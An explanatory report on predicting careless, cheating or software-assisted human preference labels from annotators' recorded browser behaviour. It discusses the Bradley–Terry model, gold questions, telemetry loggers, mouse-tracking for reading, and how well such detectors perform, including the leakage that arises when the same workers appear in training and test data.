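# Detecting low-quality human feedback from annotators' recorded behaviour

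## Preference labels and the ways they go wrong

Behavioural telemetry is a time-stamped record of an annotator's clicks, scrolls, pointer movements, key presses and window changes while labelling. Since 2011, researchers have used such records to predict bad work in crowdsourcing, where a requester posts small paid tasks online for many people to do. In 2025 and 2026, a few studies applied this approach to preference labels, which record an annotator's choice of the better of two AI outputs. AI developers use large numbers of these labels to train and evaluate their systems. Some are careless labels, given without the reading or thought the task requires. The label alone rarely shows whether the annotator took care, because a comparison of two AI outputs seldom has an answer that anyone can look up, so researchers hope to use the recorded behaviour to tell.

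### The comparison task

In one item from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is a 356-word numbered list of factors to consider, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Four annotators labelled each pair of responses, choosing the better one or calling a tie. If they chose a winner, they also marked whether it was significantly or only slightly better, a judgement known as preference strength. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, list the necklace item among those on which the annotators disagreed.

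Many items require more reading. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators grade their preference on six options, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", or choose a seventh if neither response is valid. They also write a justification of one or two sentences, and may search the web but may not use AI tools. The preceding conversation averages about 2,600 characters and each response about 1,700, so a comparison totals roughly 1,000 words, or four minutes of ordinary reading before any thinking or fact-checking. An annotator who skims can produce the same kind of label in seconds.

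### From choices to scores

Developers commonly use these choices to train a reward model, which scores outputs and whose scores then guide the training of an AI system. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

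Under the formula, the probability that an annotator prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible.

The same formula is also used to rank whole AI systems, with a score for each system instead of each response. On the public website Arena (formerly LMArena), users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the leaderboard is based on Bradley–Terry ratings calculated from these votes. The company has published the code as an open-source package, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*.

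The formula does not allow for an annotator who did not read the responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add that possibility in *How Humans Help LLMs* by assuming that an annotator judges some items carefully and chooses at random on the rest. If the annotator is careful on a share c of items, and careful annotators choose A with probability p, the chance of a label for A is c × p + (1 − c)/2. With p at 90% and c at 70%, A wins 78% of the time, so the data understate its advantage. A careless label is not necessarily wrong, because half of the random choices match the response that careful reading would have favoured.

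Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, offer a second model, in which effort multiplies the score gap inside the Bradley–Terry formula. Full effort leaves the gap unchanged. Half effort shrinks a gap of 2 to 1, which lowers the chance of preferring the higher-scored response from 88% to 73%, and no effort lowers it to 50%. The difference between the two models matters for telemetry because a log might separate good items from bad ones within a session if annotators switch between care and guessing, but may show no such break if their attention is merely lower throughout.

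### Where bad and puzzling labels come from

Carelessness often has ordinary causes. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite exhaustion, and expect unmonitored annotators to drift into answering at random to save effort. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience, who tended to describe errors as good-faith mistakes that people made when they got tired or used shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment from its keywords.

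A diligent annotator can give the same wrong label through lack of skill. In one example that Zhang and colleagues reprint, the prompt is a request for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and a response proposes the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who doesn't know number theory can read every word and still miss the mistake. The vendor for HelpSteer3-Preference therefore required annotators to have a relevant degree for science items and software engineering work experience for code.

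Some workers cheat on purpose. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,000 crowd workers, of whom 432 failed at least one of two simple test questions. Experts sorted the workers by their answers. Nearly 60% of those 432 were "fast deceivers", who typed gibberish or pasted the same text into several boxes. A smaller group, the "smart deceivers", followed the formal rules but gave useless answers, such as "one, two, three" where the survey asked for keywords. They took longer than the fast deceivers, and some of them passed the test questions. The experts saw only the answers, and Gadiraju and colleagues concede that one cannot infer a worker's intentions from them.

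Software now produces some of the answers that annotators submit. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had seen answers they believed were AI-written, and 28 of the 44 cited unusually fast completion as a sign, as many as cited an AI-like style. A requester can inspect the style of free text but not of a choice between two responses, so when software makes the choice, the page's log may hold the only evidence of it. Such a label can look reasonable and still be useless to a developer who wants to know what people prefer.

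An honest, attentive annotator may still have no settled preference to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, they found that one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such an exchange gives a rater little to have a view about. Another person scored the same neutral answer about a celebrity's merits as a role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this second case differently, as a weak preference that still carries some information.

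Careful annotators also disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues found opposed preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series that led to HelpSteer3-Preference. In the samples they examined by hand, more than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Evidence that annotators on both sides of a disagreement had read the text carefully comes from hate speech labelling. Using a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words behind each decision, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.59 between the highlights of two annotators who chose different labels and 0.57 for two who chose the same one, a pattern that inattentive misreading would be unlikely to produce.

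Only some of these problems are the annotator's fault. Cheating and secretly using software are, and so is much carelessness. A recruiter who assigns number theory to someone without the training shares the blame for the result, and nobody is at fault for an honest difference of taste. Harvey and colleagues add two problems that annotators don't cause. Instructions can be too vague to settle the answer, and items can contain too little information. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions or drop the item. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who instead treated low agreement as error and rejected the work of large groups of annotators without paying them.

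### The usual checks

A gold question is a task whose right answer the requester already knows, mixed in to test the annotator. Its answer should be nearly certain, since a wrong choice between closely matched responses is not evidence of poor work. Liu, Cai and colleagues add that it should look like the ordinary items around it. It is hard to meet both requirements with preference data, because many ordinary pairs are closely matched. Gold questions also flag some honest annotators. In the survey by Gadiraju and colleagues, over 6% of workers gave otherwise valid responses but failed a test question.

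Aggregation combines several annotators' labels on one item into a single label, by majority vote or by a method that gives some annotators more weight. It requires several labels per item and assumes that careful annotators would agree on one answer. Requesters also use these labels to judge the annotators. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel et al., 2018) describes a study that counted workers as cheaters if they disagreed with the majority more than 67% of the time. On preference pairs, such a rule could count annotators as cheaters for consistently preferring short answers. The vendor for HelpSteer2 removed the labels of annotators who consistently disagreed with others, even though *HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledges that differences can come from individual taste.

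An attention check is a planted instruction, such as a request to select the first option. It suits preference work because it needs no agreed answer about quality, but annotators can easily spot it because it looks nothing like a real comparison. It also tests only whether someone read the instruction. In a study of online polls, Pew Research Center found that 76% of bogus respondents passed both an attention check and a check for excessive speed.

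### The inference behind telemetry

Telemetry requires neither a known answer nor a second annotator. It does rely on three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that recorded behaviour indicates effort, that effort indicates label quality, and that the relation learned on some tasks or workers holds for others.

A log records pointer movements and window activity, but not where annotators look or what they think. Someone who leaves the page open during a phone call may look like a slow reader, and someone who reads without touching the mouse may look absent. Annotators who cheat also don't always rush. In a survey with a median completion time of seven minutes, Pew Research Center defined speeding as finishing in under three, and it reports that 87% of its bogus respondents were not speeders.

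Even an accurate log of effort is an imperfect guide to quality. An annotator who does not know number theory may study the algorithm at length and still choose badly, while an expert may see the error in the first line and rightly stop reading. Careless labels can also be correct by chance. If careful annotators were always right and careless ones guessed between two options, a detector that flagged every careless label and nothing else would still, on average, be flagging correct labels half the time.

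The link between behaviour and quality may also fail to transfer to new tasks or new annotators. Researchers can count errors directly only on tasks with known answers, so they often learn the link from those tasks, but the labels that developers care about have no known answers. Annotators also differ in reading speed, equipment and habits, so a model trained on a worker's earlier tasks may learn to recognise the worker instead of the signs of bad work. Researchers can guard against this by splitting the data by worker, so that no annotator appears in both the training and the test data.

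### How to score a detector

Suppose that 20 of 100 labels are careless and that a telemetry model flags 15 labels. A flag marks a label that looks suspect, before anyone decides what to do about it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Careful | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The model classifies 85 of the 100 labels correctly, so its accuracy is 85%. That is only five percentage points above the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy reached by always predicting the more common outcome, in this case that a label is careful. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 10 of 15, or 67%. Recall is the share of careless labels that the model flags, here 10 of 20, or 50%.

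These figures depend on how common carelessness is. Suppose the same model, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, were used on a workforce in which 5% of labels are careless. Out of 1,000 labels, it would flag 25 careless ones and about 59 careful ones. Its precision would drop to 30%, and its accuracy, at 92%, would fall below the new baseline of 95%.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. In the table, the model's classifications match the truth for 85% of labels. If the model had assigned its 15 flags at random, 71% would match on average (0.15 × 0.20 for the careless labels plus 0.85 × 0.80 for the careful ones). Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. Perfect agreement scores 1, and the rule that never flags anything scores 0.

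Researchers also use kappa to compare annotators with one another, often in a weighted form that penalises opposite preferences more than small differences in strength. Zhang and colleagues, who kept all the labels, report weighted kappas of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, after keeping only the three labels per item that agreed most and discarding items where even those three differed widely. The datasets also differ in their annotators and tasks, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. But it would raise kappa whether the labels it removed were careless or sincere.

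## Recording behaviour in the browser and turning it into features

A telemetry model takes numbers as input, such as seconds spent on the page or the number of scrolls. To produce them, a script in the labelling page records events, a program cleans up the list of events, and a researcher decides what to count or compare. Each step loses information that no model can recover.

### The first logger

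Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, built the logger that much later work draws on. They tested it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their script ran inside the task page and added an entry to a list whenever the worker clicked, pressed a key, scrolled, moved the pointer or switched to or from the page's window. Each entry held identifiers for the worker and the page, a time stamp to the millisecond, and a detail such as the pointer's position or the key pressed. At the end, the worker pressed a button to upload the whole list. Sending events one by one had proved less reliable, and the button also let workers choose whether to share their data.

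Raw event lists are long and repetitive because one sweep of the pointer produces many entries. Rzeszotarski and Kittur merged each run of repeated movements or scrolls into a single event that records the total distance. Merging also keeps workers from inflating their event count by scrolling continuously, since a minute of uninterrupted scrolling adds only one event. For analysis, they also divided movement and scrolling into 200-pixel units, so a 600-pixel scroll counts as three. Distances alone would not show that someone had stopped to read between two scrolls, so they added a delay event for every 200 milliseconds of waiting. A 30-second pause becomes 150 delay events.

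The log also gives a better measure of time than the platform does. Workers on Mechanical Turk often accept several tasks and leave some open while they finish others, and the platform's reported time includes the wait. In a task of picking nouns from a list, workers spent 73 seconds on average, and the platform's figure was off by an average of 21 seconds. The average error was 27 seconds for tagging images and 37 seconds for a reading test. The error was uneven, with a few workers leaving a task open for a long time before they started. Rzeszotarski and Kittur kept the difference between the two times as a separate feature.

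### Later loggers

Dang, Hutson and Lease (2016), in *MmmTurkey*, released what they believed was the first open-source package for this kind of logging. A requester assembles a task from questions in a web dashboard and attaches "auditors", small scripts that each record one type of behaviour, such as clicks, pointer movement or switching browser tabs. The requester can leave out auditors the task does not need, write new ones, and export answers and behaviour together as an XML file. Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, used the package to log 3,984 judgements of whether a web page was relevant to a search, and published the data.

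These studies described behaviour on a page as a whole, but a page often holds several annotations. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing based on Fine-Grained Behavioral Features* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2021) records behaviour separately for each annotation, which it calls a unit. In one of its tasks, workers chose an emotion for every line of a dialogue. One log shows a right-click at 30.3 seconds, after which "neutral" was selected for all 14 lines between 32.46 and 32.56 seconds while the pointer stayed in one place. Nobody can read and click that fast, so a tool must have filled in the form. Page totals, such as the number of selections and the time on the page, might look normal if the worker had left the page open for a minute.

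The features for a unit include the time spent on it, its clicks and key presses, the number of times the worker changed the answer, and the pointer's speed just before and after the annotation. To describe a whole page, Pei and colleagues take the mean, median, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each feature across the page's units. A worker who labels half the lines with care and rushes the rest can have an ordinary mean time per line, but the minimum time will be low. On a preference page, the choice, the rating of preference strength and the written justification could each be a unit. On a laptop, Pei and colleagues found that the extra logging added only 72 milliseconds of loading time and used about 3 megabytes of memory.

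### One log, four kinds of feature

Suppose that an annotator compares two responses and leaves the following log, which is invented.

| Seconds since display | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Scroll (S) | 600 pixels down |
| 40 | Scroll (S) | 600 pixels down |
| 50 | Focus change (F) | Away from the page for 20 seconds |
| 80 | Scroll (S) | 1,200 pixels up |
| 90 | Click (C) | Chooses response A |
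| 100 | Click (C) | Submits |

The totals for this annotator are three scrolls covering 2,400 pixels, two clicks, one change of focus and 100 seconds, 80% of them spent on the page. Rzeszotarski and Kittur also counted pastes, backspaces and the number of different characters typed. On a preference page, those counts would reflect how the annotator wrote the justification more than how they made the choice.

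**Times between events.** Goyal and colleagues define the dwell time of an event type as the mean time between successive events of that type. For n events of type X, this is

dwell(X) = (time of last X − time of first X) / (n − 1)

The dwell time for scrolls is (80 − 10)/2, or 35 seconds, and for clicks it is 10 seconds. Another feature averages the time between an event of one type and any other event. None of these figures accounts for the length of the text. A total of 100 seconds is ample for reading two 50-word responses but far too short for two 500-word ones, so a researcher working with preference pairs would want to divide times by text length.

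**Event sequences with gaps.** Totals and averages don't capture the order of events, which can matter more than either. Rzeszotarski and Kittur give example logs from two workers tagging an image, one "lazy" and one "diligent". The lazy worker's logged pauses are longer (5.3 seconds against 2.9), but they all fall after the last tag, just before submission. The diligent worker pauses before typing the first tag and again after scrolling back towards the image.

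Goyal and colleagues capture the order of events with templates, an idea they adapted from the classification of gene sequences. A template of length 2k + m has k fixed events, then m events of any type, then k more fixed events. Each feature counts the places where a template matches the log. In the log above, S S F S C C, the template "S C" (k = 1, m = 0) matches once. "S \* S" (k = 1, m = 1) matches the scrolls before and after the focus change. "S S \* S C" (k = 2, m = 1) matches the first five events, and it would still match if the annotator had pressed a key instead of leaving the page, because the gap accepts any event.

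Goyal and colleagues used every combination of k = 1, 2 or 3 and m = 0 or 1, plus single events. Their six event types allow almost 96,000 such templates, about 24 per logged task, so a model has to exclude most of them.

**Time-weighted similarity.** Templates register order but not pace. Suppose a second annotator produces the sequence S S S C C at 2, 5, 9, 10 and 12 seconds. To compare two logs, Goyal and colleagues first find their longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of events that occurs in both in the same order, even if other events come in between. Here it is S S S C C, the first log without its focus change. If a and b are the times between two neighbouring shared events in the first and second log, then

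time similarity = average of min(a, b) / max(a, b)

The times are 30, 40, 10 and 10 seconds in the first log and 3, 4, 1 and 2 seconds in the second. The ratios are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.125. A second factor measures how much of each session the shared events cover:

importance = (overlap time 1 / total time 1) × (overlap time 2 / total time 2)

If we count the overlap from the first shared event to the last, this factor is 90/100 × 10/12, or 0.75. Multiplying the two factors gives the two logs a similarity of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. A third annotator who made the same five moves at 5, 20, 40, 45 and 50 seconds would score about 0.41 against the first. Goyal and colleagues grouped logs by this measure and predicted that each new log would have the majority outcome of its group. With preference data, two careful annotators could get a low similarity score just because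 one had much shorter responses to read.

### What a log leaves out

Suzuki, Matsuda and Nakamura (2019), in *Additional Operations of Simple HITs on Microtask Crowdsourcing for Worker Quality Prediction*, imagine three workers whom the usual timing features cannot tell apart, because all three spend the same time on a tweet. One reads it at length before answering, one is half watching television, and one answers and then rereads it to check.

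Focus changes show that an annotator has left the task only when they switch windows on the same computer. If they ask a chatbot on their phone, the page stays in focus and the log contains only a pause followed by a click.

On a touch screen, a tap still registers as a click and a swipe as a scroll, but the browser records no pointer movement between them. Pointer features are then empty however carefully the annotator works, and a model trained on desktop logs could misclassify an annotator on a tablet as inactive.

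Rzeszotarski and Kittur found that browser extensions that block JavaScript stop the logging completely. Across their three tasks, they obtained usable logs for 362 of 390 submissions, so about 7% had none. A requester who treats a missing log as a sign of cheating may be punishing people for a privacy setting. Even where the script ran, some browsers did not report window changes and others misreported special characters. Browsers have become more consistent since 2011, but a requester who compares annotators on window changes should still check that all their browsers report them.

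### Adding operations to a one-click task

Short tasks leave little to record except time, because workers who answer a yes-or-no question about a few lines of text hardly scroll or move the pointer. Suzuki and colleagues studied one such task, in which workers judged whether a tweet would be useful to visitors to Kyoto. The plain page yielded five measurements: the time until the worker chose an answer, the time until submission, each of these times divided by the length of the tweet, and the number of times the worker changed the answer.

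Suzuki and colleagues then built a second version that hid the tweet unless the worker held down a button. This added six measurements, including how often the worker displayed the tweet, for how long, and what share of the total time that was. For each worker, they summarised every measurement by its mean, median, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and entropy, which measures how unpredictable the values are.

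The aim was to find the least accurate tenth of the workers, judged against the majority answer of ten people per tweet. Among workers who used the button, a model with all eleven measurements found 21 of the 25 least accurate (84% recall), while a model with only the five basic measurements found 16 (64%). Recall was 72% for a separate group who had worked on the plain page, 12 percentage points lower than the full model's. The full model also flagged 72 of the 230 other workers, seven more than the restricted model did, so more than three quarters of its flags were wrong.

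The least accurate worker, with 28% of answers correct, shows where the gain came from. The worker averaged six seconds per tweet, which was fast but not fast enough for the restricted model to flag. The button log showed that the worker had left more than 90% of the tweets hidden. The button is much less useful for detecting a lack of knowledge. Another inaccurate worker kept the tweets on display for twice the average time, and Suzuki and colleagues believe this worker was attentive but knew too little about Kyoto or sightseeing.

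The median time per tweet rose from six seconds to nine, while pay stayed at 30 yen (about 30 US cents at the time) per 100 tweets. The share of workers who left before completing the 100 tweets required for payment rose from 43.1% to 47.5%, but with fewer than 500 people in each group, that difference could be chance. Among workers who did both versions, Suzuki and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy.

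### Text that appears under the pointer

A hold-to-read button records when a text was on display but not which part of it the annotator was reading, which is a serious gap when the task is to compare two long responses. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024) introduced a method that partly fills this gap. The page blurs all the text except a small area around the tip of the pointer, so people have to move the pointer along the lines to read, and its path serves as a proxy for their eye movements. The resulting times for each word correlated well with eye-tracking data for the same English texts, and more closely than times from self-paced reading, an older method in which readers reveal a text step by step.

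*Exploring Mouse Tracking for Reading on Romanian Data* (Popescu and Nisioi, 2025) used a clear spot of 102 pixels, large enough for the reader to make out a word but small enough to show which word they were on. The study spaced the lines 55 pixels apart to keep the pointer from straying onto a neighbouring line, and recorded the pointer's position 20 times a second.

Software then turns positions into reading times. The code published by the DiLi Lab, a research group that works with the method, merges neighbouring points on the same word into one stay, called a fixation as in eye tracking. At 40 recordings a second, the rate in the lab's own experiments, 12 consecutive points on the word "necklace" make a stay of about 300 milliseconds. The code discards stays shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the pointer is probably just passing, and stays longer than 4,000 milliseconds, when the reader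 has probably stopped reading. The total for a word is the sum of what remains:

total time on word w = sum of all stays d on w for which 160 ms ≤ d ≤ 4,000 ms

Researchers can also measure first reading separately from rereading. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) uses first-pass reveal time, which counts only the time a reader spends on a word during the first pass through the text.

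The two limits are adjustable defaults. One example in the DiLi Lab's notes uses 200 and 3,000 milliseconds, and the lab advises checking the recording rate before choosing. At 20 recordings a second, the points are 50 milliseconds apart, so the data cannot distinguish a stay of 155 milliseconds from one of 165. The upper limit is more of a problem for quality control. A five-second stay on one word may mean that the annotator has looked away or is puzzling over a technical term, and the code deletes it in either case.

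de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, brought the method to preference labels, with a page that blurs the prompt and both responses. Their script records when the pointer enters and leaves each character. They add the characters up into words, apply the same limits, and convert each word's total d into a z-score:

z = (d − mean) / standard deviation

They then sort the words into six bins, from 0 for a word with no recorded time to 5 for one at least a standard deviation above the mean. Because the scale is relative to the annotator's own times on that item, the bins show which words got more attention but not whether the annotator read quickly or slowly overall. Detecting careless labels would also require the original times. Even then, a fixed cut-off could flag a careful annotator who reads fast, since the five volunteers in the Romanian study, all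 working under supervision, averaged between 436 and 604 milliseconds per word.

The pointer often crosses one response on its way to the other, so de Langis and colleagues count a section as read only after the pointer has spent at least one second in it. They also excluded the 1.9% of trials in which the annotator had uncovered fewer than 10% of the words. Excluding them is sensible in a study of reading, but a requester looking for careless labels would want to examine those trials. Some may be accidents, since annotators who moved on by mistake could not go back.

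Blurring also changes the task for annotators. Of 68 people who answered a survey after a pilot, 20 mentioned the pointer method. Eight of them liked it, some because the small window helped them concentrate, and seven complained that it slowed them down. De Langis and colleagues advise requesters to adjust pay accordingly.

The pointer does not follow the eyes exactly. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* reports that people sometimes stop on individual words and sometimes sweep across the text at a more constant pace. In a steady sweep, the pointer may spend less than 160 milliseconds on a short word, and a clear spot 102 pixels wide around the pointer can show the next word before the pointer reaches it. People may therefore have read a word even if it has no recorded time.

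## Predicting errors on tasks with known answers

On a task with known answers, researchers can count each worker's errors and test how well telemetry predicts them. They train a model on the features and results of some submissions, then use it to predict the results of the others from their features alone. Most of the experiments use cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into five or ten parts, test on each part in turn after training on the others, and combine the results.

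### Ticking nouns, tagging images and answering questions

Rzeszotarski and Kittur ran three experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, workers were paid five cents to tick the nouns in a list of 40 words. Twenty-one workers submitted 185 lists with usable logs. The average list had 11 nouns, so a worker who ticked nothing would have got 73% of the words right. The workers averaged 83%, slightly less than they would have scored by ticking only half the nouns. With the pass mark at 80%, 116 lists passed and 69 failed, which gives a majority-class baseline of 62.7%.

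A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of learned yes-or-no questions about their features, predicted passes and failures with 83.2% accuracy and a kappa of 0.61. It used the number of clicks, the number of boxes the worker touched, and the difference between Amazon's time and the logged time. The first two features nearly reveal the result by themselves. On an average list, a worker needs three correct ticks to reach 80%, so anyone who touched only two boxes must have failed, regardless of effort.

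Rzeszotarski and Kittur saw this problem and trained a second tree without those two features. It relied on scrolling, pointer movement and the time difference, and reached 78.3% with a kappa of 0.53. This tree is the fairer test of whether behaviour reveals effort, and it still beats the baseline by almost 16 percentage points. Some of the overlap remains, though, because the pointer travels further when a worker ticks more boxes.

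In the second experiment, workers typed three to five tags for each of four images. For half of the submissions they requested, Rzeszotarski and Kittur asked workers to pretend to be clever cheaters and do as little as they could without getting caught. Many of the pretend cheaters did acceptable work anyway, so Rzeszotarski and Kittur pooled the two halves and had two raters judge the tags. The 52 workers made 114 submissions, and the raters agreed that 17 of these were clear cheating. Always predicting honest work would be right 85.1% of the time. A decision tree that used only the total time and the number of different characters typed was right 93.0% of the time, making about eight mistakes instead of 17.

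The raters also scored each submission on two five-point scales. A regression model, which predicts a number instead of a class, produced predictions that correlated with the average score at r = 0.59, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match and 0 is no linear relation. The square of r is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, here about 35%. Among the 81 submissions that the raters considered acceptable or better, r was 0.46, so the model could do more than separate cheats from everyone else. As with the tick boxes, the log contains part of the finished work, since someone who types very few different characters cannot have typed many different tags.

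The third experiment is the closest of the three to preference labelling. Workers read a passage about Marie Curie or about voyages around the globe and answered nine questions. The 63 usable submissions came from 45 workers, who got 5.3 questions right on average. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.26, so the predictions accounted for only 7% of the variation.

Carelessness may have been rare in this group. Workers could answer one of the nine questions from the wording of another, without looking at the passage, and only four submissions had the wrong answer to it. Most of the mistakes probably came from workers who read the questions but misunderstood the passage, and behaviour logs contain little evidence of that kind of mistake.

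The reading model also shows that a feature's meaning depends on the task. Workers with shorter delays between keystrokes tended to score higher, and Rzeszotarski and Kittur suggest that this is because many high scorers copied their short answer from the passage and pasted it in, which produces no typing delay. But if an annotator pasted in the justification for a preference label, a requester might reasonably suspect that a chatbot wrote it.

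### When the same workers appear in training and test data

For the noun task, Rzeszotarski and Kittur also predicted the exact share of words in each list that the worker got right. Using behaviour alone, their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual shares and accounted for 11% of the variation. Adding the worker's identity to the features raised these figures to 0.89 and 80%.

The 21 workers submitted almost nine lists each, and most did about equally well every time. A model that has seen some of a worker's lists can therefore predict the quality of the others from the worker's ID. Rzeszotarski and Kittur give no result for worker ID alone, so it is unknown how much behaviour contributed to the 0.89. But the size of the jump suggests that knowing who did the work was much more useful on this task than knowing how they moved the pointer.

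It also raises a doubt about the models that did not include identity, because behaviour can identify people. Suppose 20 workers each label ten items. Ten workers are always right and ten are always wrong, and each has a distinctive pointer speed that depends only on their mouse. If researchers hold out one item per worker, a model can use the speed to match each held-out item to the same worker's other nine, and so predict all 20 results correctly. If they hold out whole workers instead, the speeds are useless and accuracy falls to about 50%, the same as guessing.

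This is leakage, meaning that the training data contain information about the test answers that the model would not have in real use. Goyal and colleagues point out that the 2011 experiments used the easier kind of split, with the same workers in both the training and test sets. Measuring how much this inflated the results would require repeating the analysis on new workers, and Rzeszotarski and Kittur did not publish their data.

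Such a split is reasonable if the requester plans to use the model on later work by the same annotators, as a company that employs them for months might. On an open platform such as Mechanical Turk, the workforce changes constantly and most people who take up a task are new to the requester. A model for that setting has to work on annotators who are not in its training data, and only a split by worker tests this.

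Goyal and colleagues tested their models both ways. The models predicted whether each of 3,984 relevance judgements from 106 workers was correct. Experts' judgements served as the correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy, workers also in training data | Accuracy, new workers |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict "correct" | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Single decision tree on totals and times | 61.5% | 60.4% |
| Random forest on totals and times | 67.4% | 67.9% |
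| Random forest on event sequences | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Groups of similar logs | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| Worker's past record, no behaviour | 69.6% | Not applicable |
| Past record and event sequences | 70.3% | Not applicable |

A random forest is a set of decision trees (50 here), each trained on a different random sample of the data, that vote on the prediction. The best forest beat the baseline by 3.2 percentage points on new workers, or about 130 of the 3,984 judgements. None of the three new behavioural models did worse on new workers than on familiar ones, so their predictions do not seem to have depended on identifying individual workers. This is good evidence that the relation between behaviour and errors also holds for new workers, but the relation is weak.

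The single decision tree, which Goyal and colleagues modelled on the 2011 work, did worse than no model. Its features had some value, since a forest with the same features reached 67.9%. Single trees easily fit chance patterns in the training data. Rzeszotarski and Kittur limited their trees to a few features to prevent this, but Goyal and colleagues gave theirs the whole list of totals and times, so the comparison is not an exact replication.

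The models did no better at a second task, predicting a worker's accuracy over the last five judgements. For new workers, the mean squared error fell from 0.0562 for a constant guess to 0.0473 for the best forest. The typical error, measured as the square root of those figures, fell from about 24 percentage points to 22.

Suzuki and colleagues also split their data by worker. On the plain version of their tweet page, the model flagged 18 of the 25 least accurate workers (72% recall) and wrongly flagged 69 of the other 225. Flagging the same number of workers at random would have caught about nine of the 25. The model's accuracy was only 70%, though, while a rule that never flagged anyone would have been 90% accurate. This gap is partly deliberate, because they cared most about recall and added artificial examples of poor workers to the training data so that the model would not label everyone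 good.

### Drawing boxes and outlines

Drawing leaves a much fuller record than reading. In the image experiment by Pei and colleagues, 258 workers drew boxes around all the people in 200 images. The measure of quality was the overlap between the worker's box and the correct one:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

If the correct box is 100 pixels square and the worker draws one of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. Pei and colleagues called a box low-quality if its overlap was below the average for all boxes.

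For single boxes, a random forest reached 70.0% accuracy against a baseline of 60.8%. For whole images, scored by the average overlap of their boxes, it reached 83.4% against 66.3%. A single decision tree of the kind used in 2011 again fell just below the baseline, at 65.4%, while forests like those of Goyal and colleagues reached about 74%. Most of the further improvement came from recording behaviour separately for each box. The forest's accuracy rose from 67.8% with page totals alone to 83.1% with summaries of the behaviour on each box.

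Not all of this reflects the workers' effort, because some images are harder than others. When Pei and colleagues gave the forest only the size and visual complexity of the image, it still reached 75.8%, which accounts for more than half of the total gain over the baseline. The behavioural features may also partly reflect difficulty. A small figure in the background needs a small box, which takes a short pointer movement no matter who draws it. Difficulty matters less for single boxes, where the attributes of the box alone gave at most 63.6% and behaviour gave 69.6%.

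The forest that predicted the amount of overlap gave higher scores to boxes that took longer to draw and lower scores to boxes where the pointer moved fast just before the worker started or finished. This makes sense because a careful worker slows down to place the corners. However, Pei and colleagues calculated these correlations with the predicted quality, so the correlations describe what the model learned and not necessarily what makes a box accurate.

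Both of these tests split the data by image, so the same worker could appear in both the training and test sets. Pei and colleagues split by worker only when they predicted the quality of a worker's boxes across the whole task. The baseline there was 72.0%, and a forest trained on 100 workers reached about 80%. They also treated each worker's first image as a gold question and used the result to predict the quality of the rest, which worked less well than any of the behavioural models. However, a single gold question is a weak test, and a requester would normally use several.

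A smaller study suggests that the subject of an image affects how well behaviour predicts the quality of the work. In *Predicting Quality of Crowdsourced Image Segmentations from Crowd Behavior*, Sameki, Gurari and Betke (2015) paid workers two cents an outline to trace objects by clicking points around them, and collected five outlines for each of 405 images. A linear model used the time taken, the number of clicks and the time per click to predict each outline's overlap with an expert's. Its predictions correlated with the actual overlap at r = 0.27 across all images, but the correlation was 0.40 for everyday objects, such as animals and furniture, and 0.17 for biomedical images, such as muscle cells.

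Sameki and colleagues suspect that the biomedical objects had such intricate boundaries that extra points did not necessarily make an outline more accurate. Workers may also have been unsure where a cell ended, in which case extra effort would not have helped much.

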